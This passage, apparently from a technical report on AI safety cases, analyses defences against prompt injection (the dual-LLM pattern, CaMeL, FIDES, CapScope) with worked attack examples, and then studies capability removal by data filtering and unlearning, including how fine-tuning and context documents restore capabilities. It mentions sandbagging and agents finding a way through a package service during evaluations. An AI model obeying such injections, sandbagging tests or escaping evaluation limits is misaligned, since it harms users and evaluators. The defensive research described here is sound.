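Compartments can also divide a single agent. An email assistant needs permission to send messages and must also read what strangers write, so a prompt injection in one email can make the assistant use its permissions against its user. Several recent designs give these jobs to separate models, so the model with the permissions never reads the strangers' text.

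### One model plans, another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed such a design for large language models (LLMs). A privileged model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison expects that it could "go rogue at any moment". An ordinary program called the controller passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

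1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the reply as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can distort the summary, but it never reaches a model that could act on it. Willison allowed one exception, in which the controller passes on an answer after checking that it belongs to a fixed set of categories. He still called his solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model wastes all the effort.

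The pattern also has a gap that Willison had not noticed. He credits its discovery to Google DeepMind's paper on a system called CaMeL (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

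In CaMeL, as Willison describes it, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. The software that runs the program records where each value came from. If the program would send something to an address that came from an untrusted source and isn't trusted under the user's policies, the system asks the user first.

### Labels in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that puts two labels on every piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be a simple choice between public and secret, or a list of the people who may read the data. When the agent derives something from several sources, FIDES combines their labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔:

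trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A text that draws on two documents may be sent only to people allowed to read both, and it is untrusted if either document is untrusted.

FIDES cannot tell which parts of a model's context the model used, so it labels whatever the model writes with the join of all the labels in that context. An agent that did only this would soon be useless, because after it read one stranger's email, its context and every action it proposed would be untrusted for the rest of the task.

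To avoid this, FIDES compares the label of each tool result with the label of the planner's context (the planner is the equivalent of Willison's privileged model). If the result would make the context more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the planner might see when an email arrived but not what it says. The planner then has three options:

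- It can pass the variable to a tool without seeing the contents.
- It can ask a quarantined model a question about the contents. The answer goes into a new variable with the joined labels.
- It can open the variable, in which case its own context takes on the variable's label.

FIDES checks a policy before it carries out each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules, which I will call the trusted-action rule and the permitted-flow rule. The trusted-action rule lets a tool with real consequences run only if the decision to call it came from a trusted context and its arguments are trusted. Developers can relax this for particular arguments, such as the body of a message. The permitted-flow rule lets a tool send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Ordinary code makes these checks, so an attacker cannot pass them by persuading a model.

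### An email example

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarize her three latest emails and send the summary to Ben, her manager. Ben wrote the first email to Ana, and Chloe wrote the second to Ana and Ben. The third is from Dan, a stranger, and contains an instruction to forward Ben's email to Dan. FIDES labels all three as untrusted, and only the sender and recipients of each may read it.

| Step | Label of the data | Label of the planner's context |
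|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | Trusted, everyone | Trusted, everyone |
| The assistant fetches the emails, and FIDES hides them in variables | Untrusted, {Ana, Ben}; untrusted, {Ana, Ben, Chloe}; untrusted, {Ana, Dan} | Trusted, everyone |
| The quarantined model writes a summary into a new variable | Untrusted, {Ana} | Trusted, everyone |
| The planner proposes sending that variable to Ben | Call and recipient: trusted, everyone; message: untrusted, {Ana} | Trusted, everyone |

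The last call passes the trusted-action rule if the developer lets the message itself be untrusted, but it fails the permitted-flow rule because Ben did not receive Dan's email. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let an agent send an email if the call passed either rule. An email can then break the permitted-flow rule only in a trusted context, where they assume the user wants it sent. Ben therefore gets his summary, and Dan receives nothing because the only model that read his instruction cannot send anything.

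Suppose the planner had opened Dan's email and followed its instructions. Opening the email would have made the planner's context untrusted, so the call to forward Ben's email would fail the trusted-action rule. The call would also fail the permitted-flow rule, because Dan is not allowed to read Ben's email. FIDES would block the call even though Dan had fooled the planner.

### Yes-or-no answers

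In some tasks, the planner's next step depends on what the hidden text says. If Ana asks the assistant to schedule a meeting whenever an email requests one, the planner can get a yes or no from the quarantined model on whether any email does. Constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens a model can produce, limits the output to those two answers.

FIDES can label an answer with its type, and types are ordered by how much information they can carry. A policy may then allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text. The planner reads the answer, which carries one bit. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

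A stranger may still control that bit. This is usually tolerable for a calendar entry, but not when the bit is the verdict of the hospital company's reviewer. The trusted-action rule would keep an untrusted verdict from reaching the build system, so the company would have to exempt verdicts from it.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *The LLMbda Calculus* that such exceptions are hard to audit, because nobody can tell from a given run whether an accepted value was harmless or a leak. Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of the planner they tested because most tasks in their benchmark did not need them.

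### Results on AgentDojo

That benchmark, AgentDojo, has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. Costa and colleagues paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting, using injections written by an attacker who knows the agent's tools.

With policy checks, no attack succeeded against any of the planners. Without them, a basic agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 injections and FIDES carried out 21, because the FIDES planner could still open variables and follow the instructions in them. A strict planner that could never look inside a variable allowed no attacks even without checks, but it completed far fewer tasks. This result contradicts the paper's introduction, which says that every planner allowed attacks without checks.

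These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues rejected after inspection. By AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with checks on. Across all the planners, the rejected cases included calls that the policy had in fact blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and injections that only changed the text the user saw.

Two choices made the test easier than real use. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real developer doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. Their version of the trusted-action rule also ignored the labels of a call's arguments, so it would allow a payment to an account number that the quarantined model had taken from a stranger's email. The CaMeL paper found the same gap in Willison's design.

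The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The last column is the unweighted average of the four settings.

| Model and agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o, basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
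| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| o1, basic, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44.4 |
| o1, FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

The checks halved what the basic agent could do. FIDES recovered about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a reasoning model that used the variables more skilfully. These results are from 2025, and far stronger models have since replaced both models. Some of the remaining failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

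### Asking a person

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, think this comparison understates how useful FIDES is. In practice, an agent without such checks asks a person before it does anything consequential, so a fairer measure is how many tasks an agent completes without asking anyone. Their own agent, Prudentia, adds to FIDES by telling the planner the labels and policies, requiring it to justify opening a variable, and letting it ask the user to endorse hidden text as trusted. If Ana endorses an email that lists ten jobs, the agent can do all ten without asking again.

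With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7% of the AgentDojo tasks without any approval. FIDES completed 57.1%, and a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 35.1%. Prudentia needed about 7 approvals across all the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 41.

Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would reject any action that came from an injection, but they acknowledge that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Endorsement makes a careless approval more harmful, because an instruction hidden in an email that Ana endorses becomes trusted text.

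What a user's approval covers also affects whether an agent leaks private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses an agent whose user approves a reply, but the approval covers the next message whatever it contains. An injected instruction can use that approval to send private data before the reply goes out. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the private data is not sent, although an attacker who can time the agent's steps may still learn whether the data and the reply are identical.

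### Explicit secrecy and safety

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the agent's stored data that have the same public part but may have different secrets. Let g be the combined effect on the data of the steps that the agent took in one run. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ and d₂ have the same public part, then so do g(d₁) and g(d₂).

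In other words, the steps the agent took do not copy secrets into public places. Noninterference would instead require the public result to be the same even if the agent were restarted on d₂, where it might choose different steps.

Suppose an agent looks up flights to Boston on a public website if, and only if, a confidential email announces a merger there. The agent sends the site the same words whatever the rest of the email says, so it satisfies explicit secrecy. But anyone who can see the lookup learns about the merger, so it violates noninterference. The choice of action reveals the secret, as it did for the planes in Kammüller's air traffic map. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because noninterference would in effect ban every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret. They also exclude leaks through timing and the size of network messages.

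The other part of the guarantee is safety, in the technical sense of rules that someone can check on a single run, such as a rule that the agent never makes a payment from an untrusted context. According to Costa and colleagues, explicit secrecy and safety together are enough to stop most practical prompt injections.

Even the tracking of direct copies can fail in edge cases. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL in which, roughly, a program sets a variable to "rich" and resets it only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the reset never runs and the variable never receives a secret label, so the program may email it to anyone. They wrote a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference. An agent they built in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's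 banking tasks.

Dongol takes a different approach, which permits the disclosures a task requires. He compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one could also leak. An assistant that sends Ana's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting passes this test, because she authorized that, but it fails if an injection makes it add her password reset code.

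Dongol proved that an agent with a fixed plan passes if, when it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could call. If it loses them later, the injection can act in the meantime. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call, and it covers attackers who see the agent's messages but not their timing. This defence is much simpler than FIDES, but an agent that must reply to an email it has just read cannot use it.

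### What the guarantee assumes

FIDES shifts trust from the planner's reading of strangers' text to several other things:

- **The user.** FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted. Willison had already warned that someone who can be tricked into pasting a stranger's text into the chat defeats this kind of design.
- **The configuration.** Costa and colleagues also trust the models, the instructions that developers write for them and the descriptions of the tools. An attacker who altered a tool's description could steer the planner directly.
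- **The labels.** FIDES infers who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have forwarded it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that in the deployed form of FIDES, data with a forgotten label counts as trusted.
- **The policies.** Someone has to decide which tools are consequential and which arguments must be trusted. *SPA* (2026) raises the same concern about systems with a separate policy for each tool, whose guarantees depend on every policy being correct and complete.
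- **The reach of the checks.** As *Flowsh* (2026) notes, FIDES and CaMeL track information in the program that runs the agent, and this tracking does not extend into a command-line tool.

The forgotten labels are probably the most worrying in practice, because Microsoft now offers FIDES to other developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was part of its Agent Framework. A developer who adds a tool to an agent may not think about labels, and nothing will appear to go wrong until someone attacks.

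### Attacks on actions and attacks on content

Dan cannot make Ana's assistant forward Ben's email, but he can try to make the summary false. Costa and colleagues mention an email with an instruction for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. FIDES would send that summary to Ben, because Ana requested the action and only the content is wrong. Costa and colleagues say that they do not protect against attacks that only change text. The text keeps its untrusted label, so a developer could show the user a warning or block the text, but blocking would rule out most summaries of email.

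Filters that look for injected instructions don't fill this gap. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes attacks on AI research assistants that use persuasive rewriting, or even true evidence, and contain no instruction for a filter to find. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that corrupted data still misled a dual-LLM design in about a quarter of attacks, while injected instructions almost never worked, even on an undefended agent. As models get better at ignoring injected instructions, attackers have more reason to corrupt the data instead.

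An attacker can also use an injection to misuse an action that the policy permits. In the AgentDojo tests, the policy let an injection create a calendar event with no other participants, because the event revealed nothing to anyone. An attacker could still fill someone's calendar with false appointments.

The planner can also make mistakes without an attacker. One banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if it noticed a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the payment amounts, which FIDES labelled as trusted, but the payment descriptions were hidden. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no policy, and AgentDojo counted the task as a success, but the planner had guessed. Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow control can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks,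 because it does not catch a model that invents facts or misunderstands the request.

### Permissions fixed before the agent reads

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a harness for coding agents, and is unusually clear about the system's limits. A harness is the software that runs a model and carries out its tool calls. Before any agent reads the project, a model uses only the user's request and the file names to predict which permissions the job will need. CapScope then fixes these as an upper limit. A coordinating agent divides the work among other agents, each with a smaller set of permissions, and CapScope checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

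For example, one agent might run the tests while another edits the code. If an attacker plants an instruction in the test output to replace a security key, the agent that reads it can't carry it out, because that agent has no permission to edit code. A single policy for the whole job could not block the edit, because the job requires editing code.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small repair jobs with injections in five places, such as a comment or the test output. The attack took effect in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, 33 with the best single policy and 47 with no restrictions. CapScope completed 68 repairs and the unrestricted agents 72, but its runs took more than twice as long on average. The model proposed the injected action in 34 of the CapScope runs, and the permissions blocked nearly all of these attempts. All the tests used one inexpensive model, and the jobs were much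 simpler than most real maintenance.

Bouras and colleagues write that CapScope is "not a confidentiality mechanism". An agent allowed to read one file and write another can move data between them. They add that an injection can misuse any permission held by the agent that reads it, and that a permitted test command runs whatever code the project contains. They recommend sandboxing and information-flow control for these cases. A safety case for CapScope could use this list almost unchanged to identify the harms that need another argument.

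### A guarantee or a better filter

The designers know that these systems leave content unprotected, but they argue that a firm guarantee about actions is worth more than a filter that usually works. Willison says that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attacks and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

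Training a model to resist injections has the same problem. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. They also describe researchers breaking twelve published filters and similar defences by designing attacks against each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and most were originally reported to allow almost no successful attacks.

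However, Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers of action-level defences have relied on the same kind of evidence, a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed. They tried an adaptive attack on one such defence, Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent had cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test was small and used a weak model and one type of attack. The proof for FIDES, like Moon and Varshney's, does not depend on a sample of attacks, but a benchmark score is little evidence that a developer's labels and policies are right.

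I find the designers' reply convincing for an assistant like Ana's, where forwarding private email to a stranger is much worse than a bad summary. It is weaker for the hospital company. A guarantee about actions could stop a comment in a patch from making the reviewer search the private code for encryption keys, but not from winning an approval, because approving patches is part of the reviewer's job. To protect the verdict, the company still needs defences that usually work but are not guaranteed to, such as training the model to ignore such comments.

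## Removing dangerous capabilities

The hospital company's remaining precaution was to keep malware out of its model's training data, hoping the model would then be unable to help anyone make any. Developers of larger models make similar claims about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they use "removal" to mean several different things.

### Four things called removal

Data filtering means leaving material out of the training data. Unlearning means training a model normally and then adjusting its weights to erase what it learned about a subject. Refusal training suppresses a behaviour by teaching the model to turn down certain requests. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and withhold a tool it would need, such as a web browser or a command line.

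| Kind of removal | What is left in the model | Usual way back |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Related knowledge and general reasoning | Teaching the model the missing material, or showing it in context |
| Unlearning | Much of the information, in tests so far | Brief fine-tuning |
| Refusal training | The whole capability | A jailbreak or brief fine-tuning |
| Withheld tools | The whole capability | Handing over the tool |

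*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, cites an argument that safety fine-tuning often adds only a suppressive "wrapper" around capabilities that remain. Withholding a tool does not change the model at all. A model with no network connection cannot send an email, but it can write one just as well, and anyone who can change its settings can restore the connection in seconds. A safety case that relies on a missing tool is therefore a control argument, and the developer has to show who can grant the tool.

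### The inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI*, the 2024 cyber template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, describes what a developer must show to claim that a system lacks a dangerous capability "even absent any safeguards". The argument moves from a broad claim to test results, starting with risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, the AI system helps someone with technical skills but no security expertise find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.

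The developer then picks proxy tasks, in this case security puzzles that require finding a hidden piece of text. It sets a threshold by measuring how well people at different skill levels do without the system. If a non-expert using the system does no better than non-experts are expected to do, and in particular does not reach the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer concludes that the system does not provide the help in question.

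The conclusion needs three premises:

1. The system lacks the capability.
2. The tests would have revealed the capability if the system had it.
3. Nobody can restore the capability in the setting that the safety case covers.

To support the first premise, Goemans and colleagues propose that developers test whether the system can help with at least the easiest attacks, because a system that can't is unlikely to help with harder ones. Developers can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so they also have to watch for new ones after release. Harm could still spread faster than the developer notices and responds. Goemans and colleagues list this as a defeater, a specific reason why the claim might be false even though the evidence is true.

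The second premise fails if the evaluators did not try hard enough, or if the model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Under the template's strictest standard, evaluators give the model tools, build it into an agent, fine-tune it, and continue until further effort brings little improvement. Even then, evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model happens to fail, and a government may have better private fine-tuning data than they do. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds to allow for such gaps.

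The third premise is harder to satisfy in some settings than in others. People who use a model through a company's website usually can't retrain it, but they can paste documents into its context window. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and modify the model in any way, and its developer can't withdraw the copies if the argument turns out to be wrong.

Evaluators give the model tools during tests for dangerous capabilities, so the absence of a tool in the finished product cannot support an inability argument. Data filtering can support one because it helps explain why a model failed a test. The model may have been unable to do the task, or the evaluators may have failed to get it to, and a record showing that the model never saw the relevant material makes the first explanation more likely.

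### Absent or suppressed

Suppose a model fails a test on 1,000 unrelated facts, and someone then trains it on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200. If the model never learned the facts, it will still do no better than guessing on the 200, because the 800 contain no information about them. If all the facts are stored in the model and it has only learned to suppress them, the training may undo the suppression, and the model will then answer correctly on the 200 as well.

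Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this difference to test unlearning. They first defined removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could settle by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the model's weights after training and U(θ) its weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

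I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the organization had been founded in the other year, the weights would look the same apart from chance. The condition closely resembles noninterference, with the fact as the secret and the weights as what the observer sees.

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, on sets of questions such as the years of historical events. They tuned each method so that accuracy on other subjects fell by no more than 5%. They then retrained the model on 628 of the supposedly forgotten questions, tested it on 157 others, and calculated

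recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts the model learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method, which means the methods had left most of the information in the model.

The result was different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly beforehand. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not much more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A developer who tests unlearning on freshly taught facts can therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

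A low recovery rate would not prove that the information was gone, since a method might hide each fact in a different way. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, and Deeb and Roger point out that this makes it hard to apply to a skill such as programming. Writing malware is largely such a skill, so the hospital company could not use the test without adapting it.

### Filtering out biology and medicine

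In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and left out text related to biological threats. Their filter flagged any document with at least two blocklisted terms. The strict version dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and let the harmless ones through. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

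O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, against 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on unrelated subjects.

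O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training, including circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

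In another test, fine-tuning on ordinary text unrelated to biology soon undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked knowledge of biological threats. A model can't learn about biological threats from such text, so the knowledge that reappeared must already have been in the circuit-broken models.

Ten thousand steps amount to 305 million tokens, only about 1/1,800 of each model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not very large, and that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands.

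Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each one with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well unless circuit breaking was added, which impaired their use of the summary. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

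In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

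They needed 13 times as many tokens to undo the token filtering as to undo a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many to undo whole-document filtering, the kind that O'Brien and colleagues used. The two teams compared different safeguards and measured recovery differently, so their results don't contradict each other, but a safety case can't treat "ten times as resistant" as a constant.

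Filters also miss some of the material they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. A developer who claims that a model never saw a subject is in effect claiming that the filter missed too little of it to matter.

### Genome and protein models

Biologists use models that predict DNA or protein sequences much as a language model predicts text. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of the training data. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the omission made the model worse at tasks involving human viruses.

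Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people and, for comparison, another on viruses that infect bacteria. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better, on 12 human viruses that neither copy had been trained on. Perplexity was 3.83 before fine-tuning, 3.73 for the comparison copy and 3.55 for the copy trained on human viruses. The difference between the two copies was not statistically significant.

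On a separate prediction task about a virus missing from all the training data, the copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and an existing specialized tool scores 0.8. This is fairly weak evidence of a partial recovery. Black and colleagues had shortened the model's context window to save computing power, which may have lowered its score.

Without an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, nobody could say how much of the lost ability had returned. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training their own protein models, with and without viral proteins, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on others. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost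 all of the lost performance, at a computing cost of less than $80 for the largest model.

Larger models needed more training to catch up, so the amount required might become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to catch up after fewer tokens. The larger models did learn faster, but they also had more to catch up on. The study measured how well models predict properties of viral proteins, and nobody has yet established how such scores relate to the danger of misuse. The team also trained only one model of each kind, so chance may account for some of the differences between sizes.

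### Larger models and removable modules

Rathi and Radford found that filtering makes more difference in larger models, as did Maiwald and colleagues. But the gap between filtered and unfiltered models can widen even while the filtered models improve. In one test by Maiwald and colleagues, on how changes to a protein affect it, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, and by 0.071 in the filtered models. The cyber template compares a system with a fixed threshold, which a large enough filtered model could cross even if an unfiltered one would be far above it.

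Filtering also takes a useful capability away from everyone, including the vaccine researchers who need it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose putting each sensitive subject into a part of the model that the developer can switch off. They add small modules to each layer, so that the layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

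Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the shared part, and E₂ to E_N are the modules for subjects such as virology or cybersecurity. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on cybersecurity text, the cybersecurity module always learns from it, and the shared part learns from it about half the time.

Some of the sensitive material therefore reaches the shared part. Even so, models with a module switched off performed much like models trained on filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. They also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtered models and better than models that had undergone unlearning. But that fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues say their test models a limited adversary, and they expect fine-tuning on more data to recover some of the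 removed capability.

A company could use such a model to serve virologists and schoolchildren from one set of weights. The safety argument for the schoolchildren would be a control argument, because it would depend on the company's account checks and on nobody stealing the weights. An inability argument would require a copy with the module deleted.

### The routes back

A developer who relies on the third premise has to consider every realistic way of restoring the capability.

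**Further training** takes little computing power. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 at current prices. O'Brien and colleagues expected good data to be the bottleneck, because the documents and questions they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material should be harder to collect. Data is less of an obstacle for protein models, since most of the relevant sequences are public. Retraining also takes skill, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that coding agents are reducing the skill needed, and that filtering slows people down without stopping them.

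**Documents in the context window** can supply the missing material without any training, and a model with a search tool can find them itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who could give the model a search tool could also search without the model, so the model would add little. This argument holds for their 1,000 questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the relevant passage. It is less convincing when the answer has to be pieced together from fifty papers that the person could find but not understand.

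**A second model** can supply what the first one lacks. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning an open model on the outputs of a well-protected frontier model closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. Both developers could have had sound tests showing that neither model would give dangerous help by itself, so a reviewer has to ask what the two can do together, as with compartments.

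**Re-derivation** means the model works out the missing knowledge from what it was allowed to learn. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal covers only facts that nobody could guess. Some dangerous knowledge is like that, such as the result of a laboratory measurement, but much of the rest consists of methods that a good enough scientist or programmer could reinvent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter.

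The evidence from protein models is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap between its performance on viral proteins and the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning in one set of tests, and 33% in another. The unfiltered model also improved when fine-tuned on the same data, and it stayed ahead. But when the researchers left out only some families of viruses, the models remained worse on those families, so training on the other families did not fill the gap. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* adds that filtered models may already contain relevant signals in their internal representations that a simple statistical tool can detect.

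The models in these filtering experiments had at most about 7 billion weights and could not carry out research, whereas frontier models in 2026 can. In July, OpenAI's agents found a new way through a package service the day after the company restarted its evaluations, and they could not have read about that flaw in their training data. The fact that a small model stays ignorant after filtering is therefore weak evidence that a frontier model would. Evaluators testing a frontier model for inability have to give it time, computing power and room to experiment, because a quick question mainly tests what it remembers.

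### What removal protects

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model limits what someone can obtain by misusing it. In a security claim, that knowledge is the asset, and the adversary is anyone who wants the model's help in using it. Filtering training data supports the claim better than unlearning or refusal training does, most clearly for facts that are hard to find and impossible to deduce.

Removing dangerous capabilities does not stop a model from leaking secrets in its context window. A model with no knowledge of malware can still copy the hospital company's private code into an explanation, since copying requires no expertise.

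Removing a capability also does not make a model's outputs true, and it makes them worse within the filtered subject. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered medical questions with nonsense about bacteria. Others gave fluent but false answers, such as that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. A user who did not know about the filter might mistake such an answer for an ordinary one.

Filtering training data also works poorly on tendencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, while a model can produce toxic text, or try to comply with a harmful request, without knowing anything in particular. The reviewer's readiness to believe a comment in a patch is such a tendency,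 and the company could not have prevented it by leaving out any particular set of documents.

### A reviewer that has never seen malware

The company's filter does very little to support the claim "cannot harm hospitals". The harm comes from approving a bad patch, which the reviewer can do without understanding malware. Reviewing patches also undoes the filter, because an outsider who submits a malicious patch puts malware into the reviewer's context window.

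Filtering may even make the reviewer worse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity are closely intertwined, so it is unclear whether filtering can limit the first without also limiting the second. Rathi and Radford's results suggest what might go wrong. Their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, and learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered model did, but they were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. They seemed to have learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is enough for refusing medical questions.

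A code reviewer that worked this way might notice that a patch looked strange but be unable to tell whether it was dangerous. Malware may not even look strange, since it consists mostly of ordinary operations, such as opening files and sending data, used for harm. Rathi and Radford make a similar point about toxic language, which is built from words that a model has seen in harmless contexts. They cite earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognizing toxicity. None of this work tested malware detection, so the concern is reasonable but unconfirmed.

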